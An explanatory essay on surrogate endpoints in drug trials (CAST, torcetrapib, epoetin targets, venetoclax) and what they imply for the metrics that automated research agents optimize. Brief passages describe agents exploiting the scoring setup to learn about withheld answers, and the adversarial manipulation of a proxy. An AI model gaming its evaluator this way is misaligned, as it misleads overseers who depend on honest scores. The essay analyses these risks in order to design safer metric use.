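# Which Metrics Automated Research Agents Can Safely Optimize: Lessons from Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials

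## Proxies, surrogate endpoints and agents that run experiments

A heart disease drug is supposed to prevent heart attacks and deaths. Heart attacks take years to add up, so trials often measure blood cholesterol instead and count the drug a success if cholesterol falls. AI agents that run machine-learning experiments are judged by similar substitutes. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, describe an agent at Amazon that repeatedly rewrote the training code of a book recommender. They scored each version on a single measure, how often the six books the system places closest to a purchase include the book the customer bought next.

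The metric an automated research agent optimizes stands in for a result that takes longer to measure, just as a cholesterol reading stands in for a patient's health. Medical researchers have used such substitutes for decades, and some drugs improved the marker but raised the death rate. That experience bears on the newer question of what happens when a program does the selecting and nobody checks each choice.

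The *true outcome* is what one wants to improve, such as survival for a drug, or a training method that works on new models for an AI agent. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the true outcome. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives everyday examples, such as test scores for education and step counts for health. Neth grants that proxies are useful because the true outcome is often too complicated to measure and people still have to make decisions.

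A *surrogate endpoint* is a proxy, such as tumour size on a scan, that a clinical trial uses in place of how patients feel, function or survive. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a joint glossary of the US drug regulator and the National Institutes of Health, also requires scientific evidence for expecting the surrogate to predict benefit or harm to patients.

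An *optimizer* is any process that tries options and keeps those that score best on a proxy. Examples include a research agent (an AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and acts on the results by itself) and a university department that promotes people by publication count. *Search pressure* is how strongly the optimizer selects on the proxy, and its simplest measure is the number of candidates tried for each one kept. A benchmark that works for picking the better of two training scripts may be useless for picking the best of two hundred, because the search pressure is much higher.

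### Why trials use surrogates

A randomized trial uses chance to assign patients to a treatment or a comparison, often a placebo (an inert pill). The two groups are therefore similar on average in age, severity of illness and everything else, including things nobody recorded. If one group then does better by more than luck would explain, the treatment is the likely cause. Training the same model twice, with and without one change to the code, follows the same logic.

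The trouble is size. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, point out that many factors besides the treatment affect how long a patient lives, which dilutes the effect that a trial is trying to see. Rare events make it worse. Suppose that 2% of patients on placebo die within a year, and that a good drug brings this down to 1.5%. By the standard formula, a trial needs roughly 10,800 patients in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Now suppose the same drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points, and patients differ from one another with a standard deviation of 15. About 140 patients in each group are enough, and nobody has to wait a year. (The numbers are invented, but not unusual.)

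Mike Lauer, an official at the National Institutes of Health, writes in the agency's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) that trials with surrogates are easier, faster and cheaper, mostly because they need fewer patients. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Drug Development*, Chen, Tian and Millen give ethical reasons for using surrogates as well as logistical and economic ones. Researchers testing an anthrax vaccine, for example, measure antibodies in the blood because they can't expose volunteers to anthrax to see who falls ill.

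A marker that predicts an outcome isn't necessarily a surrogate for it. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smokers have them, but cleaning the fingers doesn't reduce the risk. A marker can be excellent at predicting who will fall ill and still not show whether a treatment helps. (The glossary's term for such a marker, in people who already have a disease, is a prognostic biomarker.) For a surrogate, the change a treatment makes in the marker has to predict the change it makes in the patient's outcome. DeMets and colleagues state two requirements. The marker and the outcome must correlate strongly, and the treatment's effect on the marker must capture its whole net effect on the outcome. The second is the one that usually fails, since a treatment can act on the patient in ways that don't affect the marker. A treatment can even improve a marker associated with good health and leave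 patients worse off, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

Cancer patients whose tumours shrink under treatment live longer than patients whose tumours don't, but this doesn't establish that tumour response is a good surrogate for survival. Ritchie and colleagues tested it across 24 randomized trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. If response were a good surrogate, the trials in which the drug most improved response should also be the ones in which it most improved survival. The correlation between the two effects was 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89), so the effect on response accounts for about a third of the variation in the effect on survival. The effect on the time patients live without their cancer growing was no better a predictor, with a correlation of 0.42. The intervals are wide enough to fit either a decent surrogate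 or a nearly worthless one.

Some markers do work as surrogates. Blood pressure, for example, has held up in trials of drugs that lower it, though DeMets and colleagues warn that such a result belongs to one class of drugs and may not carry over to the next. US regulators account for this by grading surrogates. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group calls a surrogate *candidate* if it is still under evaluation, *reasonably likely* if it has a strong rationale but not enough clinical data, and *validated* if it has both a clear mechanism and clinical data showing that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. Even a validated surrogate is validated only for a defined context. AI benchmarks have no comparable grading, and an agent will optimize any metric it is given.

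### The loop a research agent runs

Much of the current work copies a design called autoresearch, a 630-line script by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a frozen file that computes the score, a training file that the agent may edit, and plain-language instructions to iterate, keep a log and retain only improvements. Karpathy's version trained small language models for five minutes at a time on one graphics processor.

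Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, wrote their own version of the loop out in full. Slightly condensed, one pass goes like this:

1. Read the log of earlier experiments.
2. Propose one change, with a written reason for it.
3. Edit the code, and check that the change fits the computing budget.
4. Log the plan and run the experiment.
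5. Read the score off the output and add it to the log.
6. If the score beats the best so far, keep the change. If not, undo it. Start again.

Selection happens only in step 6 and depends only on the score. In this version, any gain counts, even one due to chance, whereas Chandran and colleagues required a new version to beat the old one by a set margin. Safdar and Saadeldin found that the selection rule also affected what the agent proposed. Their agent favored small, safe changes, which they attributed mostly to the keep-or-undo rule, since it keeps only changes that immediately improve the score.

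It is less clear how much of research fits into such a loop. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's figure that its agents finish, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) set a harder task, which was to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of that technique's gains. However, Owen and Bye count the open-ended optimization of a defined metric among the things AI can already do, and the choice of metric matters most in that part of research.

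An agent in this loop is in roughly the position of a drug company with a marker to improve, but it tries far more candidates. A company may screen thousands of compounds in the laboratory, but few of them reach a randomized trial in patients, and each trial takes months or years. An agent whose runs take five minutes can complete up to 288 experiments a day on a single processor. The Amazon project ran more than 220 experiments in twelve weeks, even though a single run of its larger system took 9 to 19 hours. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, nine agents worked in parallel for a combined 800 hours, shared their findings, and could submit results for scoring as often as they liked.

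An agent can also act on the measuring setup. A cholesterol pill can't reach the laboratory that tests the blood sample, but a research agent writes and runs code, and it may have access to the code that computes its score. For this reason, Karpathy's scoring file is frozen, and Amazon's agent could read its evaluator but not change it. Wen and colleagues went further by removing the correct answers from the agents' workspace and having the agents send their predictions to a remote server, which returned only a score. This prevents agents from reading the answers directly, but every score still reveals a little about them, and some agents have used such openings.

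Nobody reviews each step. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which used a similar loop to search for models that are easier to interpret, instructed its agent not to pause to ask whether to continue. If the agent stopped anyway, it automatically received the message "Continue", typically until it had done 50 to 200 iterations. Safdar and Saadeldin list every human intervention in a run of about ten weeks and roughly a hundred experiments. There were nine, including the initial brief and the decision to stop. People widened the agent's access to tools, moved it to harder datasets and nudged it when it got stuck. They never chose a hypothesis, wrote code or decided what a result meant. By contrast, a regulator must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it, and may refuse to accept the surrogate.

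### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the general warning about using proxies as targets. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a pattern seen in past data tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The best-known version, that when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces that wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

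*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes how the colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for each rat's tail in 1902. Residents brought in thousands of tails. Rats without tails soon turned up around the city, perhaps spared so that they could breed, and some people began to farm rats.

The law covers several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four:

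- Regressional, or selection on noise: the proxy is the true outcome plus some error, so the top scorers are partly the good candidates and partly the lucky ones.
- Extremal: the search pushes the proxy to values far outside the range in which anyone observed its link to the true outcome, and out there the link no longer holds.
- Causal: the optimizer intervenes in a way that breaks the link, for example by raising the proxy directly, like a teacher who changes the grades.
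- Adversarial: another party with goals of its own knows which proxy counts and produces high scores that serve those goals, as the rat farmers did.

Noise is the mildest of these and the only one that affects every imperfect proxy. If true quality and error are both normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the winner's lead over the field is error. The winner is still the best bet, but its score overstates its quality. The extremal form is harder to anticipate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the two to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's limit, a fault that readings from calm days would not reveal.

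*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the causal form with a hypothetical case in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are longer. Selecting for length then makes answers longer without making them better. The paper set the adversarial form aside because the models of 2022 were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and warned that its results might break down once models could. That exclusion is hard to defend for agents that can inspect the code around their own scores. John and colleagues argue that selection on an imperfect proxy is enough to create pressure to manipulate it, even without ill intent.

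Not every proxy fails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the proxy too far is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Which one applies depends on how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount. Neth notes that the proxy and the true outcome can reach their maximum together, and John and colleagues stress that the failure is often only partial. In one encouraging case, a 2026 study by Anthropic, the best method that research agents found for making a model safer also held up in a separate audit and on a model 4.5 times larger.

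Chandran and colleagues observed that their agent optimized whatever metric it had and never checked whether it was the right one. Wen and colleagues think the main difficulty in automated alignment research is already shifting from having ideas to finding metrics that agents can optimize without overfitting. Whoever sets up the loop must therefore decide, for each metric, how the agent may use it. The agent may optimize the metric on its own and keep whatever scores best. It may optimize only within limits, such as a cap on the number of candidates, or only with a person approving what it keeps. The last option is to let people report the metric but not let the agent select on it.

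## Drugs that improved the marker and harmed patients

In the 1980s, cardiologists had a heart-rhythm marker that predicted sudden death and several drugs that improved it. They prescribed the drugs widely before anyone had counted deaths in a large trial. The first trial big enough to count them ended early because the drugs were killing people.

### Encainide and flecainide after a heart attack

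A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and the electrical system that times its beats. Many survivors then have extra beats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, a paper in the philosophy of medicine, recounts that doctors wanted to suppress these beats because they pump too little blood and can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a disordered quivering that kills within minutes unless someone stops it.

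The link between irregular beats and death was real. Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I* cites an earlier study in which patients with runs of rapid extra beats more than a week after a heart attack had twice the usual risk of sudden death. The evidence that treatment helped was much weaker. The trial's registry entry, copied in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, states that only beta-blockers had reduced deaths, and beta-blockers do many things besides steadying the rhythm. No other rhythm drug had shown a significant benefit, and some trials did not show even a favorable trend. The planners explained that most of the trials were small, did not pick patients with frequent extra beats, and may have used the wrong drugs or doses. This was plausible, but a similar explanation could be given for almost any disappointing trial.

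*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Pratt and Moye, 1990) reports that the manufacturers' earlier experience with encainide and flecainide covered more than 3,000 patients and gave no indication of the harm found later. Heart patients often die of heart disease, so without a placebo group it is hard to tell which deaths a drug has caused.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients at 27 centers in June 1987. It took people who had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient and checked the effect with a portable heart monitor. Patients could continue only if a drug suppressed their extra beats. Of the 2,309 people who entered this phase, 1,727 (75%) passed, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989).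 The trial then randomly assigned patients to active treatment or a placebo.

So the marker had already improved in every patient who went on to take a drug. The keep-or-undo rule in an autoresearch loop applies the same filter. CAST is close to a direct test of whether passing such a filter predicts improvement in the true outcome.

The investigators stopped encainide and flecainide in April 1989, after patients had spent an average of ten months in the trial. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports the full results. The trial had assigned 432 patients to encainide and 425 to its placebo, and 323 to flecainide and 318 to its placebo.

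| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Echt and colleagues found no difference between the groups in fainting, nonfatal dangerous heart rhythms, heart failure or new heart attacks. A monitoring committee that tracked only these nonfatal outcomes and the suppression of extra beats would have missed the harm.

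Pratt and Moye note that the placebo group's rate of death from irregular rhythm was unusually low, about the same as in earlier trials of survivors who had no irregular beats. One possible reason is that the trial selected patients whose irregular beats a drug could easily suppress, and these patients may have been healthier to begin with. If so, irregular beats were a poor guide to which patients in this trial needed help.

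Echt and colleagues could not say why the drugs killed patients. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, describe the usual proposal. Both drugs block the sodium channels that set off each heartbeat, which also slows the electrical signal as it crosses the muscle. In a scarred heart, the signal can run in a loop and repeatedly excite the same tissue. The loop continues only if the tissue ahead has recovered by the time the signal returns, and a slower signal gives it longer to recover. If this is right, the action that removed the extra beats also made a fatal rhythm easier to sustain. The proposal is a weaker explanation for the excess deaths from other heart causes, most of which involved shock after a new heart attack.

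The third drug in the trial, moricizine, still looked acceptable in 1989, so the investigators continued to compare it with placebo in about 1,300 patients. They stopped in August 1991 because of excess deaths. A later trial tested d-sotalol, which acts on potassium channels instead, in a similar group of patients. Lane and Tinker report that 5.0% of patients died on the drug and 3.1% on placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have extended the CAST finding from heart attack survivors to patients with almost every kind of abnormal heart, without direct data.

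### The lorcainide trial

A small British trial of lorcainide, a drug in the same class as flecainide, had pointed to the danger nine years earlier. John Hampton, one of its investigators, described the trial in a 2015 article for the James Lind Library. The trial rested on the same belief as CAST. Lorcainide had already suppressed irregular rhythms in animals and extra beats in some patients. Hampton's team planned to study its effect on rhythm first and leave mortality for later.

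In 1980, researchers randomized 95 people with suspected heart attacks, within an hour of admission, to lorcainide or placebo for up to six weeks. They chose a size of about 100 because that was enough to detect a 25% reduction in serious arrhythmias. This marker improved. Hirji and Fagerland (2009), in *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, report that in the sixth week 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients still available had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. By then, 9 of the 48 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo.

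Hirji and Fagerland point out that the rhythm comparison leaves out patients who died, and they use a hypothetical trial to show how misleading this can be. Each group has 100 patients, half of whom have severe arrhythmias at the start. Of those 50, 25 die on placebo and all 50 die on the drug. In each group, none of the other 50 patients die, and ten develop severe arrhythmias. At the end, 35 of the 75 survivors on placebo have severe arrhythmias (47%), compared with 10 of the 50 survivors on the drug (20%). The drug appears to control severe arrhythmias because it killed everyone who started with them. A research agent's score has the same flaw if it averages only the runs that finish, because a change that makes the hardest runs crash will raise the score.

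Hampton explains why the deaths did not worry the team. The overall death rate was about what they expected, the causes of death showed no pattern, and small trials often produce odd results. They had also not named death as an outcome in advance, and under the rules of trials, an unplanned finding could only suggest a hypothesis for another study. That is a good rule that prevents many false alarms, but in this case nobody ran the other study.

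*The Lancet* and several cardiology journals rejected the paper. The manufacturer abandoned lorcainide for commercial reasons, and the investigators moved on to clot-dissolving drugs. Their report appeared in 1993, four years after CAST showed that similar drugs increased deaths. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the investigators then acknowledged that earlier publication might have given "an early warning of trouble ahead".

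Hampton still thinks nobody can know whether chance explains the nine deaths, though the drug seems the likelier cause. In 1988 a review of 14 trials of lidocaine, an older rhythm drug, estimated that it raised the odds of early death by about a third, with an interval from a 2% reduction to a 95% increase. Hampton cites work suggesting that pooling the earlier trials as they came in could have helped doctors avoid tens of thousands of early deaths.

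### Torcetrapib and the drugs that followed it

The torcetrapib case began with much better evidence. HDL, or high-density lipoprotein, carries the "good" cholesterol in the blood. In 1976, the Framingham study of heart disease linked low HDL cholesterol to cardiovascular deaths, and many later studies found the same link. Kaur, Pandey and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of HDL-Raising Drugs on Cardiovascular Outcomes*, cite a 2 to 3% lower risk for each extra milligram per deciliter of HDL cholesterol.

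Blocking a protein called CETP seemed a promising way to raise HDL cholesterol. CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL and into LDL, or low-density lipoprotein, the "bad" kind. Armitage, Holmes and Preiss (2019), in *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*, trace the interest in blocking it to 1990, when researchers in Japan described people with no measurable CETP and very high HDL cholesterol. In rabbits, blocking CETP reduced the build-up of fat in the arteries. In healthy volunteers, the CETP blocker torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by up to 90%.

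Pfizer's ILLUMINATE trial randomized 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All took atorvastatin, a standard LDL-lowering statin, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL cholesterol was up 72% and LDL was down 25% in the torcetrapib group. Torcetrapib would have ranked above almost anything else available on a score that combined the two.

The trial ended in December 2006, after 82 deaths on torcetrapib and 51 on atorvastatin alone. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) reports that a month earlier the trial's safety board had told Pfizer there was no reason to stop. The final count was 93 deaths against 59. Heart attacks, strokes and the other events the trial was meant to prevent were also more common on torcetrapib, at 6.2% against 5.0%.

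The leading explanation is a side effect unrelated to cholesterol. *The Off-Target Effects of Torcetrapib* describes a rise in aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and lose potassium. Systolic blood pressure rose by about 5 points. Armitage and colleagues think this probably outweighed any benefit from the cholesterol changes.

The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports one finding that does not fit the aldosterone account. Patients whose blood pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less. This is weak evidence, because patients were not randomly assigned to larger or smaller rises, and very sick patients may respond differently to the drug. The trial's investigators also found more deaths among patients with larger falls in potassium, which does fit the account, but they could not rule out that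 blocking CETP was itself harmful.

The later drugs in the class are informative because their developers knew what to look for. *Safety and tolerability of dalcetrapib* (2009) describes tests of whether dalcetrapib triggered aldosterone production in human adrenal cells, with torcetrapib as the comparison. The table, from Armitage and colleagues, lists the large trials of all four drugs. Apolipoprotein B is a protein carried by LDL and other harmful particles, so its level indicates how many of these particles are in the blood. A hazard ratio below 1 means fewer cardiovascular events on the drug.

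| Drug | Patients | HDL cholesterol | Apolipoprotein B | Systolic blood pressure | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | +72% | −15% | +5.4 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | +27% | 0% | +0.6 | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.16) |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | +132% | −19% | +1.2 | 1.01 (0.92 to 1.11) |
| Anacetrapib | 30,449 | +104% | −18% | +0.7 | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97) |

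Later drugs of the same type lacked torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure and did not harm patients, but they had little or no benefit. Dalcetrapib is the clearest test of raising HDL cholesterol because it changed little else, and it did not benefit patients. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL cholesterol and had no detectable effect on cardiovascular events. Anacetrapib reduced events by 9%, and Armitage and colleagues calculate that its effect on the harmful particles accounts for the whole benefit. They also suspect that the evacetrapib trial stopped too soon to detect a gain of that size, since anacetrapib's benefit emerged only after two years. Merck, which made anacetrapib, did not seek approval for it.

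Other evidence points the same way. Kaur and colleagues pooled 12 trials of HDL-raising drugs and found no reduction in deaths. Nor did larger increases in HDL go with fewer deaths, although only six trials had the data for that analysis. Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein (2021), in *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, add the genetic evidence. People who inherit variants that raise HDL cholesterol alone have no less heart disease. The CETP variants that had encouraged drug developers also lower LDL cholesterol, and the protection follows the LDL. (Some of these authors work for a company developing another CETP inhibitor, which it designed to lower LDL, so they have an interest in this conclusion.)

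CETP inhibitors also interfered with the measurement of LDL cholesterol. The usual formula estimates it from other blood readings by assuming that certain fats travel in certain particles, and these drugs change which particles carry those fats. In the anacetrapib trial, a routine laboratory test showed a 41% fall in LDL cholesterol, but a more exact method, which physically separates the particles first, showed a 17% fall. Although nobody had tampered with it, a test that had worked well for statins overstated the effect of a drug with a different mechanism.

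### Haemoglobin targets in kidney disease

Failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates the bone marrow to produce red blood cells. Patients become anaemic as their haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red cells, falls. Manufactured versions of the hormone raise haemoglobin, so patients need fewer transfusions. Patients with higher haemoglobin also lived longer in observational studies, and many kidney specialists concluded that they should raise haemoglobin all the way to normal.

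Besarab, Bolton and colleagues (1998) gave epoetin, a hormone that increases red cell production, to 1,233 dialysis patients with heart disease. They aimed for a haematocrit (the share of blood volume taken up by red cells) of 42% in one group and 30% in the other. The drug raised haematocrit in the high-target group as intended, but when they stopped the trial, 183 patients in that group had died, compared with 150 in the low-target group. Within each group, however, patients with higher haematocrits died less often, possibly because healthier patients respond better to the hormone.

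The CHOIR trial, which Singh, Szczech and colleagues published in 2006, enrolled 1,432 patients who were not yet on dialysis. Both groups received epoetin alfa, but one had a haemoglobin target of 13.5 grams per deciliter and the other a target of 11.3. Haemoglobin rose further in the high-target group, though many patients never reached 13.5. In that group, 125 patients died, had a heart attack or stroke, or were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 97 in the other group (hazard ratio 1.34, 95% interval 1.03 to 1.74). There were 52 deaths in the high-target group and 36 in the other, a difference that chance alone could explain.

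Pfeffer, Burdmann and colleagues (2009) then compared a related drug with a placebo in 4,038 patients with diabetes and kidney disease. The treated group received the drug to bring their haemoglobin to 13 grams per decilitre, while patients on placebo received it only if their haemoglobin fell below 9. The two groups had similar numbers of deaths, but 101 patients in the treated group had strokes, compared with 53 in the placebo group.

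Nobody has fully explained the harm. The hormone can raise blood pressure and promote clotting, and a high target leads doctors to give very large doses to the patients who respond least. A later analysis of CHOIR linked high doses to worse outcomes, but it could not separate the effect of the dose from the effect of poor health in the patients who needed it.

Unlike in the heart rhythm case, the marker here is useful over part of its range. Correcting severe anaemia spares patients transfusions, but using the same drug to reach a higher haemoglobin target harms them. A trial that tested only the modest target would not have revealed the harm. The equivalent for a research agent is being told to maximize a metric that people validated only on small improvements.

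### Cancer drugs that delayed the disease

Cancer trials often measure how long patients live before their cancer grows, but a drug can delay that growth and still shorten patients' lives. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) describes an example from several trials of diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic estrogen, which the US Veterans Administration ran in prostate cancer patients between 1960 and 1975. High doses shrank tumours and delayed the disease better than a low dose or a placebo, but patients on high doses died sooner, almost surely because the drug damaged the heart.

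Venetoclax is a recent example. It blocks a protein that keeps some cancer cells alive, and doctors already used it to treat certain leukaemias. In early studies it also shrank multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. In the BELLINI trial (Kumar, Harrison and colleagues, 2020), 291 patients whose myeloma had returned or resisted treatment received two standard drugs plus either venetoclax (194 patients) or a placebo (97).

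Venetoclax nearly doubled the median time before the cancer grew or the patient died, from 11.5 months on placebo to 22.4. But in the same analysis, about 21% of the venetoclax patients had died, compared with 11% of the placebo patients. Infections were a large part of the problem, killing eight patients on venetoclax during treatment and none on placebo. In March 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration halted enrollment in myeloma trials of the drug. The gap in survival narrowed with longer follow-up, so the early figures probably overstate the lasting harm.

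Progression-free survival counts deaths as well as tumour growth. Venetoclax still scored far better on it because the relapses it delayed greatly outnumbered the deaths it added. A combined score that includes the true outcome can improve while that outcome gets worse, if a more frequent event dominates the total. Other cancer drugs have failed less dramatically, such as bevacizumab, which delayed progression in breast cancer without a demonstrated gain in survival.

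### Markers that held up

Most patients feel no benefit from lower blood pressure. Ellenberg explains that regulators accept it as an endpoint because large trials had shown that lowering it prevents strokes and heart attacks. Manufacturers of new blood pressure drugs therefore needed to show only that their drugs lower it. The early evidence for blood pressure was much like the evidence for extra heartbeats. In both cases, people with worse readings died sooner and there was a plausible reason why. But before relying on blood pressure alone, researchers gave people drugs that lowered it and counted the strokes.

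The evidence for LDL cholesterol is even stronger. Armitage and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 26 statin trials, with about 170,000 participants, which found that after the first year of treatment, each reduction of 1 millimole per liter (about 40 milligrams per deciliter) cuts the risk of heart attack and stroke by about a quarter. The size of the increase in HDL cholesterol did not predict the effect on risk.

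LDL is also supported by evidence that most markers lack, because drugs that lower it in different ways all benefit patients. Statins slow the body's production of cholesterol, ezetimibe blocks its absorption from the gut, and the newer PCSK9 inhibitors help the liver clear it from the blood. These treatments have little in common except that they lower LDL, so a side effect of one can't explain the benefit of all. Nurmohamed and colleagues report that inherited variants affecting the same targets give similar protection for the same reduction in harmful particles. There was no comparable evidence for extra heartbeats. Only beta-blockers had saved lives, and they may have done so through some effect other than suppressing extra heartbeats.

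Torcetrapib lowered LDL cholesterol by about a quarter. Judging by the statin trials, that should have prevented some heart attacks. The link between LDL and heart disease still held, but the drug also had a separate, harmful effect that no number of statin trials could have revealed.

Markers can also fail to show a drug's benefit. Ellenberg describes a trial of interferon gamma in chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder. The drug prevented serious infections but did not change the laboratory markers that researchers thought explained its effect. An optimizer that selected drugs by those markers would have rejected it.

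The table sorts the cases by the most likely cause of failure. The causes for CAST, torcetrapib and the haemoglobin trials are still partly conjecture.

| Cause of failure | Case | Marker | Result for patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The action that improves the marker also does harm | Encainide and flecainide | Fewer extra heartbeats | 63 of 755 died, against 26 of 743 on placebo |
| A separate effect of the drug does harm | Torcetrapib | HDL up 72%, LDL down 25% | 93 deaths against 59 |
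| A separate effect of the drug does harm | Diethylstilbestrol, high dose | Smaller tumours, slower progression | Shorter survival |
| A separate effect of the drug does harm | Venetoclax in myeloma | 22.4 months without progression, against 11.5 | About 21% died, against 11% |
| The marker does not cause the outcome | Dalcetrapib and evacetrapib | HDL up 27% and 132% | No detectable benefit |
| The target lies beyond the useful range | Epoetin alfa in CHOIR | Haemoglobin target of 13.5 instead of 11.3 | 125 serious events against 97 |
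| The comparison leaves out the dead | Lorcainide | Severe arrhythmias in 2 of 24, against 13 of 34 | 9 of 48 died, against 1 of 47 |
| The drug distorts the measurement | Anacetrapib | LDL down 41% by one method, 17% by another | Events down 9%, in line with the smaller figure |

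## Tracing how an action can raise the proxy without helping

A treatment can raise a marker by a route that doesn't help the patient, and it can also harm the patient by a route that doesn't affect the marker. These routes are easiest to find by drawing a diagram of the treatment, the marker and the true outcome, with an arrow wherever one could affect another. The diagram should also include anything that might affect two of them at once, such as how ill the patient was to begin with. Drawing it requires no data. The same method works for a research agent, with a code change in place of the treatment and the score in place of the marker.

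The drawing can only include routes that somebody thought of. A drawing for torcetrapib would have shown cholesterol, but people would have needed a hint to add aldosterone. It's still worth making the drawing first, because it takes an afternoon and helps people decide what else to measure.

### Four ways a surrogate fails

In 1996 the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets drew four causal diagrams in which a surrogate endpoint misleads. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reprints the figure.

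The marker may not be on the causal path. The disease affects both the marker and the patient's survival, so the two are correlated, but changing the marker doesn't affect survival. HDL cholesterol is probably an example. In software, careful programmers write more comments and make fewer errors, but an agent rewarded for adding comments won't make the program more reliable by adding them.

A disease may also harm patients through several paths, while the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the marker. The improvement is then real but smaller than you would expect from the marker. Similarly, an agent scored only on arithmetic may well improve a model's arithmetic, but anyone who reads the score as a measure of general reasoning will expect too much.

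The opposite error can occur when a treatment helps patients through a path that doesn't affect the marker. With interferon gamma, for example, the marker stayed flat while patients benefited.

Finally, the treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease, as torcetrapib did on blood pressure. This is the usual explanation when a marker improves but more patients die. It fits the heart rhythm drugs in CAST less well, because the same action may have both improved the marker and killed patients. If so, nobody could have removed the harm and kept the benefit.

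*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* distinguishes three ways a given treatment can affect survival: entirely through the marker, partly through it, or not through it at all. In the third case, the treatment changes the marker and survival by unrelated routes. The marker and survival can improve together in a trial in all three cases, so the average results alone don't show which one applies.

### Prentice's definition

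In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) proposed that a marker can stand in for an outcome only if a test for a difference between treatment groups in the marker is also a valid test for a difference in the true outcome. This was stricter than the standard other statisticians accepted at the time, which was a biological rationale and a good enough correlation with the outcome.

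Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the true outcome. The definition then comes down to three criteria:

- P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y). The surrogate carries some information about the outcome.
- P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S). For someone who already knows the surrogate, the treatment tells nothing more about the outcome.
- E[P(Y | S) | Z] ≠ E[P(Y | S)] whenever the treatment changes S. The changes in the surrogate must alter the average risk and not cancel out.

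(Prentice wrote them for the time until death. The key condition is then λ(t | S(t), Z) = λ(t | S(t)), where λ is the death rate at time t among people still alive and S(t) is the whole history of the surrogate up to then.)

The condition in the middle is the demanding one. To see what it does, split the outcome by the value of the surrogate:

P(Y | Z) = Σ P(Y | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z), summed over all values s.

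Treatment appears in both factors. If the condition holds, it drops out of the first and can affect the outcome only by changing how many patients have each value of the surrogate. A treatment therefore can't affect the outcome if it doesn't affect the surrogate.

Suppose that two-year survival is 60% among patients whose tumours shrink and 30% among the others. A new drug raises the share of patients whose tumours shrink from 20% to 50%. If the two survival rates stay the same, overall survival rises from 36% to 45%. But if the drug is also toxic and lowers both rates by ten percentage points, overall survival falls from 36% to 35%, even though the tumour measurements are the same in both cases.

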